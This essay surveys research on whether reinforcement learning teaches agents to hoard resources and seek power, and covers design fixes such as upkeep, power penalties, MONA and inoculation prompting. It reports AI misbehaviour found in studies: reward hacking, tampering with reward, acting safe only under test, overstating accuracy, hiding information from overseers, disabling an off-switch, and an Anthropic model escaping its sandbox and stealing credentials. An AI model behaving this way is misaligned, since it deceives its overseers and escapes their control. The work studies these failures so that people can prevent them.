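In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alexander Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Turner argues that the reward strengthens the computations that led to the rubbish going in the bin, such as turning towards rubbish when it comes into view. Thoughts about the button played no part in earning the reward, so training has not strengthened them. If the agent later works out what the button does, it has no particular motive to seize it.

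One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

This argument does little to reduce the concern about resources. In the 100-coin firm, holding more coins is associated with earning more reward in almost every episode. If agents tend to learn what accompanies reward instead of learning to want reward itself, they are more likely to develop a habit of gathering coins or a desire for them.

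Turner limits the claim to policy-gradient training, a family of methods that includes PPO, and says the essay does not analyse language models that first learn from text and then go through RL. Turner also allows that very broad training might be different, because thoughts about reward could help in every task, while the skills for any one task help only in that task. The same could be true of money, if enough of the tasks involve it. The pseudonymous writer gwern disputed the main claim, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. A forum post, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, cites this argument and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.

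Some AI safety writers expect long-horizon RL to produce agents that seek power, whether or not those agents care about reward. When a language model learns to predict text, the training treats the earlier words as given, so the model gets no credit for influencing what comes later. RL does give credit for consequences, because it strengthens an action according to how much reward followed, and longer tasks extend this credit to more distant consequences. These writers argue that if developers put a large share of their computing power into long and varied tasks, models will learn to steer towards outcomes in general, and power helps with most outcomes. They think earlier training on human text delays this, partly because a model can usually do well at its tasks while still playing a helpful character.

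The first half of this argument agrees with the calculations for a lone investor, in which a distant payoff justifies investing only if it is weighted heavily enough. The second half depends on whether the tasks are varied enough to teach a general method. An agent that has run the same shop 10,000 times could do well with a fixed routine. The agent in this argument reasons rather than following a blind habit, so it would spend its coins immediately in the flat-return firm.

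A reasoning agent might be working towards the score instead of the task, and may have little interest in coins themselves. If it could type 12,524 into the score field, it would have no reason to run the firm. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the danger from such agents depends on how long they think an episode lasts. An agent that expects its reward after one short job has too little time to gain much power, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode might find taking control a good way to score highly. According to the essay, it is unclear how a score-seeking agent would behave where it sees no score. It might act as though it were still in training.

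### What small agents kept from training

In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), an agent rewarded for opening chests went on collecting keys it did not need. The test had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent fetched every key before opening the last chest, which delayed the reward. Sometimes it moved toward the pictures of keys it already owned, displayed in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them.

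This experiment did measure acquisition, and an agent that reasoned about chests would not have behaved this way. It is less clear whether the agent had a habit or a value. It chased a picture of a key, which suggests a simple rule of moving towards anything that looks like a key.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that the network that chooses an agent's actions can learn a different goal from its critic, the network that estimates future reward. The agent trained on levels of the game CoinRun where a coin always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran to the right-hand end anyway. The critic gave its highest estimates at the wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials, because the network that chose its actions had learned to move right.

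Placing the coin randomly in as few as 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. So whether the habit carries over depends partly on whether training includes cases where it fails. Growth environments with a fixed end always include some, because investing stops being worthwhile near the last step. But an agent might learn from these cases only to stop investing near the end, and would still invest too much early on in a world without growth.

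Developers usually train a language model in several stages, so a habit from one stage would also have to survive the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 agents in small mazes. They trained most of the agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then trained them for just as long to reach another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

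The agents had fairly consistent preferences. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs that weren't used to calculate the scores. Agents also still favoured the shape or colour of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about what was new in the second goal.

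If language models work the same way, a preference for money learned in one stage could outlast later training on something else. An earlier stage that taught a model to care about other things could equally make that preference harder to learn. Brown and Young did not measure resource acquisition, and an agent in their mazes couldn't own anything, since each episode ended when it reached an object.

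The closest match to the missing experiment uses evolution instead of RL. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) describes a population of simulated foragers in a world where resources regrow, spreading faster where they are dense. The researchers tested 50 of these agents, each one alone, with regrowth switched off and with different amounts of food. Nine of the 50 were less greedy when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. They tended to stay near a rich patch without eating all of it, as though the food would spread.

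These nine agents left food uneaten in the test even though doing so could not produce more food, so they seem to have carried over a habit of investing. In their world, as in the apple orchard, investing meant restraint. If agents do learn lasting habits from environments where resources grow, they do not necessarily learn to grab resources. To confirm that regrowth caused the habit, researchers would have to compare these agents with others that evolved without regrowth.

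### InstrumentalEval before and after RL

For language models, the most direct question is whether RL makes them more inclined to seek power at all. He et al. (2025) built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to compare models trained with RL to models trained on human preferences. In each of its 76 written scenarios, a model describes what it would do, and a second model judges whether the answer contains behaviour that would help with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown. He et al. call this convergence.

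A comparison between models from different developers can't isolate the effect of RL, because the models also differ in size, training text and safety training. The UK AI Security Institute's *InstrumentalEval*, a public version of the test, is meant to detect resource acquisition, among other behaviours, but none of its six groups of scenarios is about acquiring resources. The closest group is about a model running extra copies of itself. GPT-4o gave instrumentally convergent answers to 85% of the scenarios in that group, 95% of those on avoiding shutdown and none of those on deception.

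*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided the first problem by following a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model's developers had published copies of it from many points in training. It first learned to imitate example answers, then trained on preferences between answers, and finally went through RL on tasks whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding.

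| Point in training | Convergent answers |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of RL | 11.8% |

Preference training raised the rate, early RL raised it by a smaller amount, and further RL brought it below where it started. Between the first and last rows, the model stopped giving convergent answers to 13 scenarios and started giving them to 3. Comparing only the first and last copies would have hidden the rise in between. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5% before preference training and RL to 22.4% after both.

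The exact rates are uncertain. When Alparslan and colleagues had a second model judge the same answers, the two judges agreed on 69% on average, and on only 55% at step 200. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. RL often makes models reason at greater length, so later copies may have had less room left to describe a plan, which could account for some of the fall.

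Even taken at face value, the fall is weak evidence about environments that reward growth. Solving a mathematics problem doesn't require the model to gather anything, and the reward arrives after one answer. The result is evidence against the idea that any RL makes a model seek power, but it doesn't show what training on a simulated year of running a business would do.

InstrumentalEval scores also depend heavily on the instructions. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short passages to the end of each scenario. The first encouraged the model to keep control of the resources it needed to finish its task, among other things. The second required it to be open and to accept being overridden. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 Instruct gave convergent answers 82% of the time with the first passage and 3% with the second.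 That difference is more than twice as large as the whole rise and fall during OLMo's training. A low score may therefore mean only that a model follows the instructions in the prompt.

### Exploits and bad advice that spread

Studies of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, give better evidence that behaviour learned through RL can carry over to other situations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models on identical tasks and finds substantially more hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the one trained with RL, than in DeepSeek-V3.

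*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trained language models in four games, each with a loophole. Models learned to behave safely only when a situation looked like a test, to copy text that raised an automatic score, to change a score field they could edit, and to overstate how often their answers were right. In some cases their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer tracking only that would have missed the exploits.

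These exploits transferred to other tasks in what the study calls "structured but limited ways". Models also picked them up when trained on another model's answers. In several cases, they were harder to remove from the model that learned them through RL than from the one that copied them. None of the four games involved acquiring resources.

Skill at finding loopholes may carry over to new situations better than a particular exploit does. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) used RL to train models to find gaps in regulations. A model trained only on historical rules found more of the loopholes in invented rules than models trained on the invented rules did, by more than 15 percentage points in the best case. The study counted the loopholes a model found but didn't measure what it gained by using them. The result fits the reasoning form of persistence, since the model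 had to recognise new opportunities.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports a much wider spread. Researchers at OpenAI trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, health advice or computer code. In many of these areas, the model then began to give malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training.

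Wang and colleagues traced the change to internal features that represent kinds of character. A "toxic persona" feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, and strengthening it in an ordinary copy of GPT-4o produced the same behaviour. References to a "bad boy" character also appeared in the reasoning of some o3-mini models. On this account, rewarding a narrow behaviour changes the model's behaviour widely because it affects which character the model plays.

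If this is right, the effects of growth training could differ a lot depending on how the agent makes money. Running a shop that profits by shipping orders on time fits the character of a competent manager. If the shop profits by deceiving suppliers, the agent might learn to act like a swindler, even in tasks that don't involve money. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

Wang and colleagues' score would also miss a model that merely wants more resources. It counts malicious, illegal or unethical answers, and explicitly excludes those that only express a desire for more power. About a tenth of their 44 test questions concern power-seeking, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. The questions record only the model's answers and don't test whether it actually takes resources.

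The damage in these experiments was sometimes easy to undo. One model became misaligned after training on insecure code, and 200 harmless examples were enough to realign it. The ICML study gives some reason to doubt that habits learned through RL would disappear as easily.

The most severe case is a large model that Anthropic researchers trained on many real training environments with exploitable flaws, described by Tangermann (2026) in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*. They meant it to represent what a company might produce if it made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its closed computing environment, stole credentials and attacked other systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when a researcher asked.

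Tangermann's account includes no measure of resource acquisition. The model stole credentials to get the answers to a test, as an agent that wanted a high score would. The theft resembles power-seeking because credentials are useful for many purposes, but an agent with a general habit of accumulating would be expected to keep collecting access it didn't need, and Tangermann doesn't report that.

Anthropic's result was also worse than that of one of Wang and colleagues' own tests, where reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. Anthropic used a different model and trained it on many flawed environments, so the variety may have mattered, as the argument about long-horizon RL would predict.

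Developers can't assume they would notice carry-over before releasing a model. After real cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for the behaviours involved, and says it is working to fix or remove training environments that reward them.

### Greedy play in language-model games

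Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, come closest to showing that RL can teach language models to grab resources. They trained models from several families through self-play. In one game, two players divide ten coins each round, and each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, each gets five.

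Two players earn an average of 50 points each per round if they always leave the coins to whoever values them more, and 27.5 if they always ask for everything. Models rewarded for their own points learned to ask for everything and ended at 27.5, while those rewarded for the sum of both players' points reached 49.9. When a greedy model played with one of these cooperative models, it earned about 51 points and its partner about 18.

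This study measured attempts to take resources directly, but the coins did not grow or carry over to the next round, so the models learned greed from rivalry alone. Asking for everything was also the best reply to a greedy opponent, so we can't tell from the result whether the models were acting out of habit or reasoning well. Piche and colleagues paired the trained models with new opponents, but always in a game the models had trained on. The RL agents in MACHIAVELLI were likewise tested only on its own collection of text games.

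Other work with competitive rewards has the same limitation. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. Harmful behaviour increased along with success, but the models were tested in the same simulations they were trained in, so the results don't show whether the behaviour carries over to other situations.

Skills learned in games can carry over to other tasks. According to *GlyphBench* (2026), an earlier study found that RL on the puzzle games Sokoban or Tetris improved a language model's results on other games, planning problems and a simulated shopping task. These tests measured the model's performance, not whether it took more than it needed, and neither game has compounding returns.

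The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because Liu and colleagues' Freeciv agent and Raghuvanshi and colleagues' clothes-shop agent were both trained from openly available language models. Researchers could put each trained agent and its untrained original through the three test firms described above, using coins in one version and an unfamiliar resource in another. If the trained agent held on to only the coins, it would have learned something about money, whereas holding on to both would mean the habit was more general. To find out whether compounding caused the habit, researchers would also need a comparison agent trained without it.

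## How changes to an environment change the incentive

A designer can limit an agent's expansion by changing the environment, the reward or the training method. In simple cases, one can calculate the effect of changing the environment. One such case is the firm that starts with 100 coins and has 100 steps, 2% growth per step, γ = 0.99 and a linear reward. Its best policy is to invest everything until step 100, which is worth 263 points at step 1.

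### One change at a time

Each row of the table changes one thing about this firm. The last column gives the points an agent would earn if it kept the old policy despite the change.

| Change | Best policy | Points | Points from the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Invest everything until step 100 | 263 | 263 |
| γ falls to 0.98 | Spend everything at once | 100 | 96 |
| Upkeep takes 1.5% of holdings per step | Spend everything at once | 100 | 61 |
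| Each step brings a 1% chance of losing everything | Spend everything at once | 100 | 97 |
| Coins above 200 do not grow | Grow for 35 steps, then hold 200 and spend the growth | 206 | 169 |
| Only the first 200 coins spent earn points | Grow for 35 steps, spend everything and stop | 141 | 74 |
| The episode lasts 10 steps | Invest everything until step 10 | 109 | 109 |

Lowering γ to 0.98 reverses the best policy, because γ(1 + g) drops just below 1. But an agent that keeps investing still earns 96 points out of 100, and training may never correct such a small mistake. At γ = 0.97, the same agent would earn only 35 points. A designer who wants to change what agents learn should therefore go well past the point where the best policy changes.

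Upkeep also has a threshold, at just under 1% per step. At 0.9%, the firm should still invest everything until the end, although it would finish with about 295 coins instead of 710. A fixed fee, like the $2 a day in Vending-Bench 2, gives no reason to stay small because a large firm pays no more than a small one.

The main objection to a low γ or a heavy upkeep is that developers want agents to save and plan. An agent whose best policy is always to spend immediately has no reason to learn either skill, and OpenAI Five won more often when its horizon was longer. A ceiling discourages saving and planning less, since the agent still has to save for 35 steps to reach it. Charging the 1.5% upkeep only on coins above 200 would lead to the same best policy as stopping those coins from growing.

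Capping the reward removes the incentive to expand further, but doesn't always give the agent a reason to stop. With γ = 1, an agent could collect 710 coins and lose no reward. If it might lose some coins, it would even benefit from holding a reserve above 200. The reward discourages a surplus only if it falls when the agent holds more than the task needs. Even that may not be enough for a weak agent. The language models in BioBlue overshot such targets when they had two to manage.

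All of these recommendations rest on calculations of the best policy, which trained agents might not follow. Researchers could easily test whether they do with a firm this simple.

### Upkeep in strategy games

Strategy game designers have long dealt with the same problem, because a game becomes dull if the best plan is always to expand. Soren Johnson, the lead designer of Civilization IV, describes the problem's history in the Civilization series on Designer Notes. In the original game, one player discovered that the best strategy was to put a city on every fourth tile. Most players did not go that far, but they usually realised that more cities were always better.

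Later games added penalties for growth. Civilization III used corruption and waste to reduce the value of extra cities, Civilization IV charged maintenance for them, and Civilization V lowered happiness as empires grew. A player's guide, *How to do better at Civ4 than you probably are*, puts the cost of a new city at roughly 5 gold per turn and warns that players who expand too quickly run out of money.

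This kind of upkeep delays expansion more than it prevents it. A city that eventually brings in 8 gold per turn still adds 3 after maintenance, and the player can build courthouses to reduce the maintenance cost. Johnson concludes that all these measures slowed players down in unpleasant ways, but having more cities was still better.

Johnson prefers a hard limit. Master of Orion has a fixed number of planets, and Endless Legend allows one city per territory. In Johnson's own Old World, players can found cities only at sites that the game places on the map at the start. But a limit on sites also makes each one worth fighting for. Tribes occupy most of Old World's sites, so players often have to take them by force. A limit on total holdings can therefore stop endless growth but still encourage players to shut others out.

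Limiting early expansion also doesn't take away the advantage of players who have already expanded. In another post on Designer Notes, Johnson writes that nations that get past this stage tend to stay stable for the rest of the game, and that this is much harder to fix than the problem of too many cities.

Upkeep can also change how players spend their time. In Warcraft III, players keep all of their gold income if their army uses up to 50 units of food, 70% if it uses 51 to 80, and 40% if it uses more. According to Blizzard, the game's developer, one purpose of upkeep was to make players attack more and spend less time building up behind their defences. Lead artist Rob McNaughton told PCGamesN that this was only part of the reason.

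Blizzard advised players to enter the highest band just before a major attack, and to make up for the lost income by taking more gold mines. A player who moves from the middle band to the highest must mine 1.75 times as much to earn the same gold. The charge on armies therefore gave players a reason to claim more territory. A designer who penalizes holding one resource should check which other resources the agent will take instead.

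### Rewarding the means

A designer can also accidentally create an incentive to accumulate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a world with three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and an agent spends a long time there before it can leave. It then passes through an intermediate state, which gives a reward of -1, and reaches the goal, which gives a large reward M. After that it returns to the common state.

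Suppose M is 100 and the agent spends an average of 98 steps in the common state each round. A full round takes 100 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20, or 5 points, because it leads to the goal. An agent that completes the round now scores 1.05 per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state scores 5. The best policy under the mistaken reward is to stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible in this world.

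Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixing of means and ends has this effect when M is large enough and the wait is long enough. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar failures in other environments where the agent can't often repeat what people really want but can easily repeat or prolong a step towards it.

The 100-coin firm has both features. Paying out all the coins gives the owner a large benefit, but the firm can do it only once, whereas it can keep coins at every step. In the version with 1.5% upkeep, the best policy is to pay out everything immediately. Suppose the designer then adds a bonus of 0.01 points per step for each coin the firm keeps.

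Paying out a coin now earns 1 point. Keeping it for one more step earns the 0.01 bonus, plus about 0.995 from paying it out a step later. The total is slightly more than 1, so the agent keeps everything until step 100, and the owner's benefit falls from 100 points to 61. If the firm ran forever, the agent would never pay out anything. It would collect bonuses worth 198 points, and the owner would get nothing.

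Scoring an agent only by its net worth goes much further than this bonus, because it makes the coins the entire goal. This can be reasonable if the owner receives the money at the end, as with the final balance in Vending-Bench 2. Net worth is a worse measure if the owner needs payments along the way, or if it includes assets that nobody will buy. EcoGym's net worth, for example, includes unsold stock.

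Developers can make the same mistake without writing the reward themselves. They often train a reward model on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. A person shown two clips of a firm may prefer the one that ends with more coins, because those coins will be useful later. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people choose between single steps in this way, a reward model that ignores their expectations about the future learns to reward future prospects as though they were immediate benefits.

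An earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge provides a real example. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and its learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. No resource grows in this task, so the experiment supports the general mechanism but isn't evidence that compounding has a special effect.

A designer should therefore reward what the owner receives wherever possible. If training needs intermediate rewards, the designer can use the repayable bonus from Straka and Schmid's Generals.io experiment. It provably leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the bonus for holdings is zero once the episode ends.

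### Penalties on power

Some methods leave the task's reward in place and subtract a penalty when the agent's power changes. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, often at random, and the agent learns to estimate how well it could achieve each one. At every step, its penalty for an action a is

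λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(∅))

where ∅ means doing nothing, Qᵢ is the reward the agent could expect if it pursued auxiliary goal i after that action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The vertical bars mean that the agent pays for gains in ability as well as losses. Without a charge for gains, it could avoid being shut down at no cost, since it can achieve more goals while it is running.

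The first tests used five small grid worlds with episodes of at most 20 steps. In one, an agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent that side effect. But in another test, the version that learned without a model of its environment still disabled its off-switch. When λ was above 1, agents never completed the tasks that ended on reaching a goal.

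*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game where patterns of cells change according to simple rules. In the most chaotic task, the agent had to create grey cells without disturbing green patterns. With one auxiliary goal, it earned 11% more reward than an agent trained without the penalty and caused 61% fewer side effects. In a task that required removing red cells, the penalty cut side effects by only about a quarter. When the penalty weight λ was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

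Some SafeLife cells multiply, but the agent's holdings do not compound, and the side-effect score measures damage to green cells instead of acquisition. The experiments therefore don't establish that the penalty would restrain a growing firm, but a calculation suggests that it could. Suppose the firm's coins sit idle when it does nothing, and its ability to achieve other goals is proportional to the coins it holds. Investing everything raises that ability by 2%, and spending everything reduces it to zero. If the firm starts with 100 coins, spends 1.96 and invests the other 98.04, it has 100 again at the next step and incurs no penalty.

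With a large enough λ, the best policy is to keep the firm at its present size and pay out the growth at every step. This policy earns about 124 points, compared with 263 from unrestricted growth and 100 from spending everything at once. It is close to what many owners would want.

However, the result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If the coins stay invested by default, the method penalizes spending but not growth, so it would encourage hoarding. The penalty is also smaller when growth is slow. Going from 100 coins to 710 in a single step would incur a penalty of 6.1λ, while growing by 2% per step would incur a total of only about 2λ before discounting.

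*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) identifies further limitations of the original method: it needs accurate estimates for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will misbehave. The paper's own method adjusts λ during use to keep the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes within a set limit.

A more targeted penalty may preserve more useful behaviour. *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising specific actions that a program can check, such as a destructive command, while keeping a reward for completing the task. It warns against penalising a lack of progress, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by doing nothing. In its tests, agents trained on a penalty without a task reward never succeeded. For a simulated business, this suggests penalising specific acts, such as fixing prices or blocking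 a rival's supplies, rather than growth itself. This is an inference, since the tests did not involve compounding returns.

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, penalise a different kind of power, which they measure as how much one agent could reduce another's reward by acting against it for one step. They subtract a multiple of this amount from the vulnerable agent's reward, so agents learn to avoid depending too heavily on each other.

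One experiment tested the penalty on power in a cooking game where two agents shared a nearby pot and each had a private pot further away. The pair made the most soup when one agent used the nearby pot and the other used its private pot, but the second agent could ruin the first one's soup by adding the wrong ingredient. With the penalty, the average task reward fell from 104.9 to 94.4, while the measured power over one agent fell from 217 to 86 and over the other from 204 to 77. In a variant where mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion that took away 100,000 points, the penalised agents gave up about 10% of their reward to avoid that risk.

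Training an agent to limit others' power over it could backfire in a competitive economy. A shopkeeper agent that wants to limit its suppliers' power over it has a reason to build up its own stock, or even take over the suppliers. A designer would have to penalise Fable 5's power over a competitor to prevent its plan to make that competitor dependent on it. Li and Dennis's experiments were fully cooperative and had no compounding returns, so they provide no evidence about either approach in a competitive economy.

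### Short horizons with approval

A designer can shorten an agent's horizon and still teach it to save if an overseer considers the long-term effects of its actions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method based on this idea, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns only from its immediate reward and the overseer's approval of each action. The overseer bases that approval on how useful the action is likely to be later, without waiting to see what happens.

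For example, an overseer who wants the firm to grow to 200 coins could give 1.1 points for each coin invested below that limit and 0.9 for each coin invested above it. Spending a coin always earns 1 point, so the agent would save until it had 200 coins and then spend any further growth. It would learn this even with γ = 0, and it would get no credit for investments that the overseer did not approve. The agent would still learn to save, but the overseer has to know when saving is sensible.

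Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve them. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model learned to hide information about nationality in the tone of its summaries under ordinary RL, but not under MONA.

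In another grid world, an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original experiment's data that agents trained with ordinary RL used this trick in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

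Blocking the camera resembles an investment because it brings no reward at first but brings reward later. MONA removes the incentive for such plans unless the overseer approves of them. This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but none of the three settings has gains that produce further gains in proportion to their size.

The main practical difficulty is the quality of the approval. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan task, the hidden use of nationality returned when they based approval on the outcomes of simulated decisions. An overseer who approved a firm's investments after checking its final bank balance would likewise restore much of the original incentive. Heath replaced perfect approval with a learned model and saw no cheating in the best run, but the intended behaviour fell to 11.9%. Those runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original,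 so longer training might have helped.

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 and recommended trying closer monitoring first. They thought MONA might become necessary for more capable agents, such as one trained to make a profit that discovers it can earn money with ransomware. MONA can't stop harmful actions that pay off in a single step, and an overseer who approves of taking a rival's customers will train the agent to do that.

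### Telling the model that the behaviour belongs to the task

Inoculation prompting tries to limit how far a behaviour learned in training carries over to other situations, without trying to prevent the behaviour during training. The developer trains the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change how it acts in general.

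In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitalisation less well, though this side effect did not appear in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained without the instruction answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When Tan and colleagues added the instruction only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

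A developer could try something similar with a business simulation, using a prompt that says to expand without limit in this game only. Ideally, the model would keep the planning skill but not the tendency to expand, just as GPT-4.1 kept writing in capital letters but not in Spanish. But planning and expanding may be harder to separate than Spanish and capital letters, and Tan and colleagues trained on fixed example answers instead of using RL. Most business simulations already include an instruction to make as much money as possible, which may partly inoculate the model by accident. None of the published experiments discussed here tested this where returns compound.

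Some evidence comes from RL on other tasks. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has used the method in training Claude models, but a separate study found that it only partly protects against reward hacking. Part of the effect may also come from using any fixed prompt in training, regardless of its content.

The unwanted behaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method that marks unsafe training data with a special token. On one set of questions, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 with the ordinary prompt, 0.43 when the prompt mentioned a simulation and 0.51 when it mentioned a quarantine. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common safety measures can hide bad behaviour that such prompts still trigger. If a model learned to expand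 only in simulations, a real company's planning tool might look enough like one to trigger the same behaviour.

### Mixing worlds that grow with worlds that do not

Training only in environments without growth would avoid rewarding expansion, but it may not teach an agent to save when saving is useful. Mixing environments with and without growth gives the agent a reason to learn when saving is useful and when it isn't. For example, half of the episodes could use the firm with 2% growth and half could use a firm where an invested coin returns exactly one coin, with γ = 0.99 in both.

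An agent that always spends immediately averages 100 points. One that always invests until step 100 earns 263 in the growing firm and 37 in the flat one, averaging 150. An agent that invests for one step, checks the return and then chooses the better policy averages 181. In the flat firm, it loses only one point by testing first.

The share of flat episodes determines how strongly training favours this check. If only 5% of episodes are flat, the agent that checks beats the one that always invests by about 3 points out of 250. A small share of exceptions can be enough, as it was in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, but the share needed in growth environments is unknown.

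The designer must also keep the agent from using the setting to guess whether returns compound. If every environment with compounding returns is a shop and every one without them is a garden, the agent can learn to invest in shops without checking the return. Each kind of setting should therefore appear both with and without compounding, and the growth rate should sometimes change during an episode. The argument for doing this in environments with compounding returns is theoretical, with some support from experiments on other tasks.

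Inoculation prompting could be combined with changes to the environment. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that inoculating only part of the training data narrows the triggers for unwanted behaviour and preserves wanted traits. In episodes where unlimited expansion earns the most reward, a developer might add an instruction to expand, and leave it out of episodes that reward moderate saving.

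Mixing growth rates mainly discourages the fixed habit of investing. An agent that values coins for their own sake would also lose reward in the flat firm, but only if the score there depends on what the agent spends. An agent that reasons well about returns would still take resources from others whenever that increased its reward, so the mixture also needs episodes in which taking from rivals or bystanders lowers the agent's reward.
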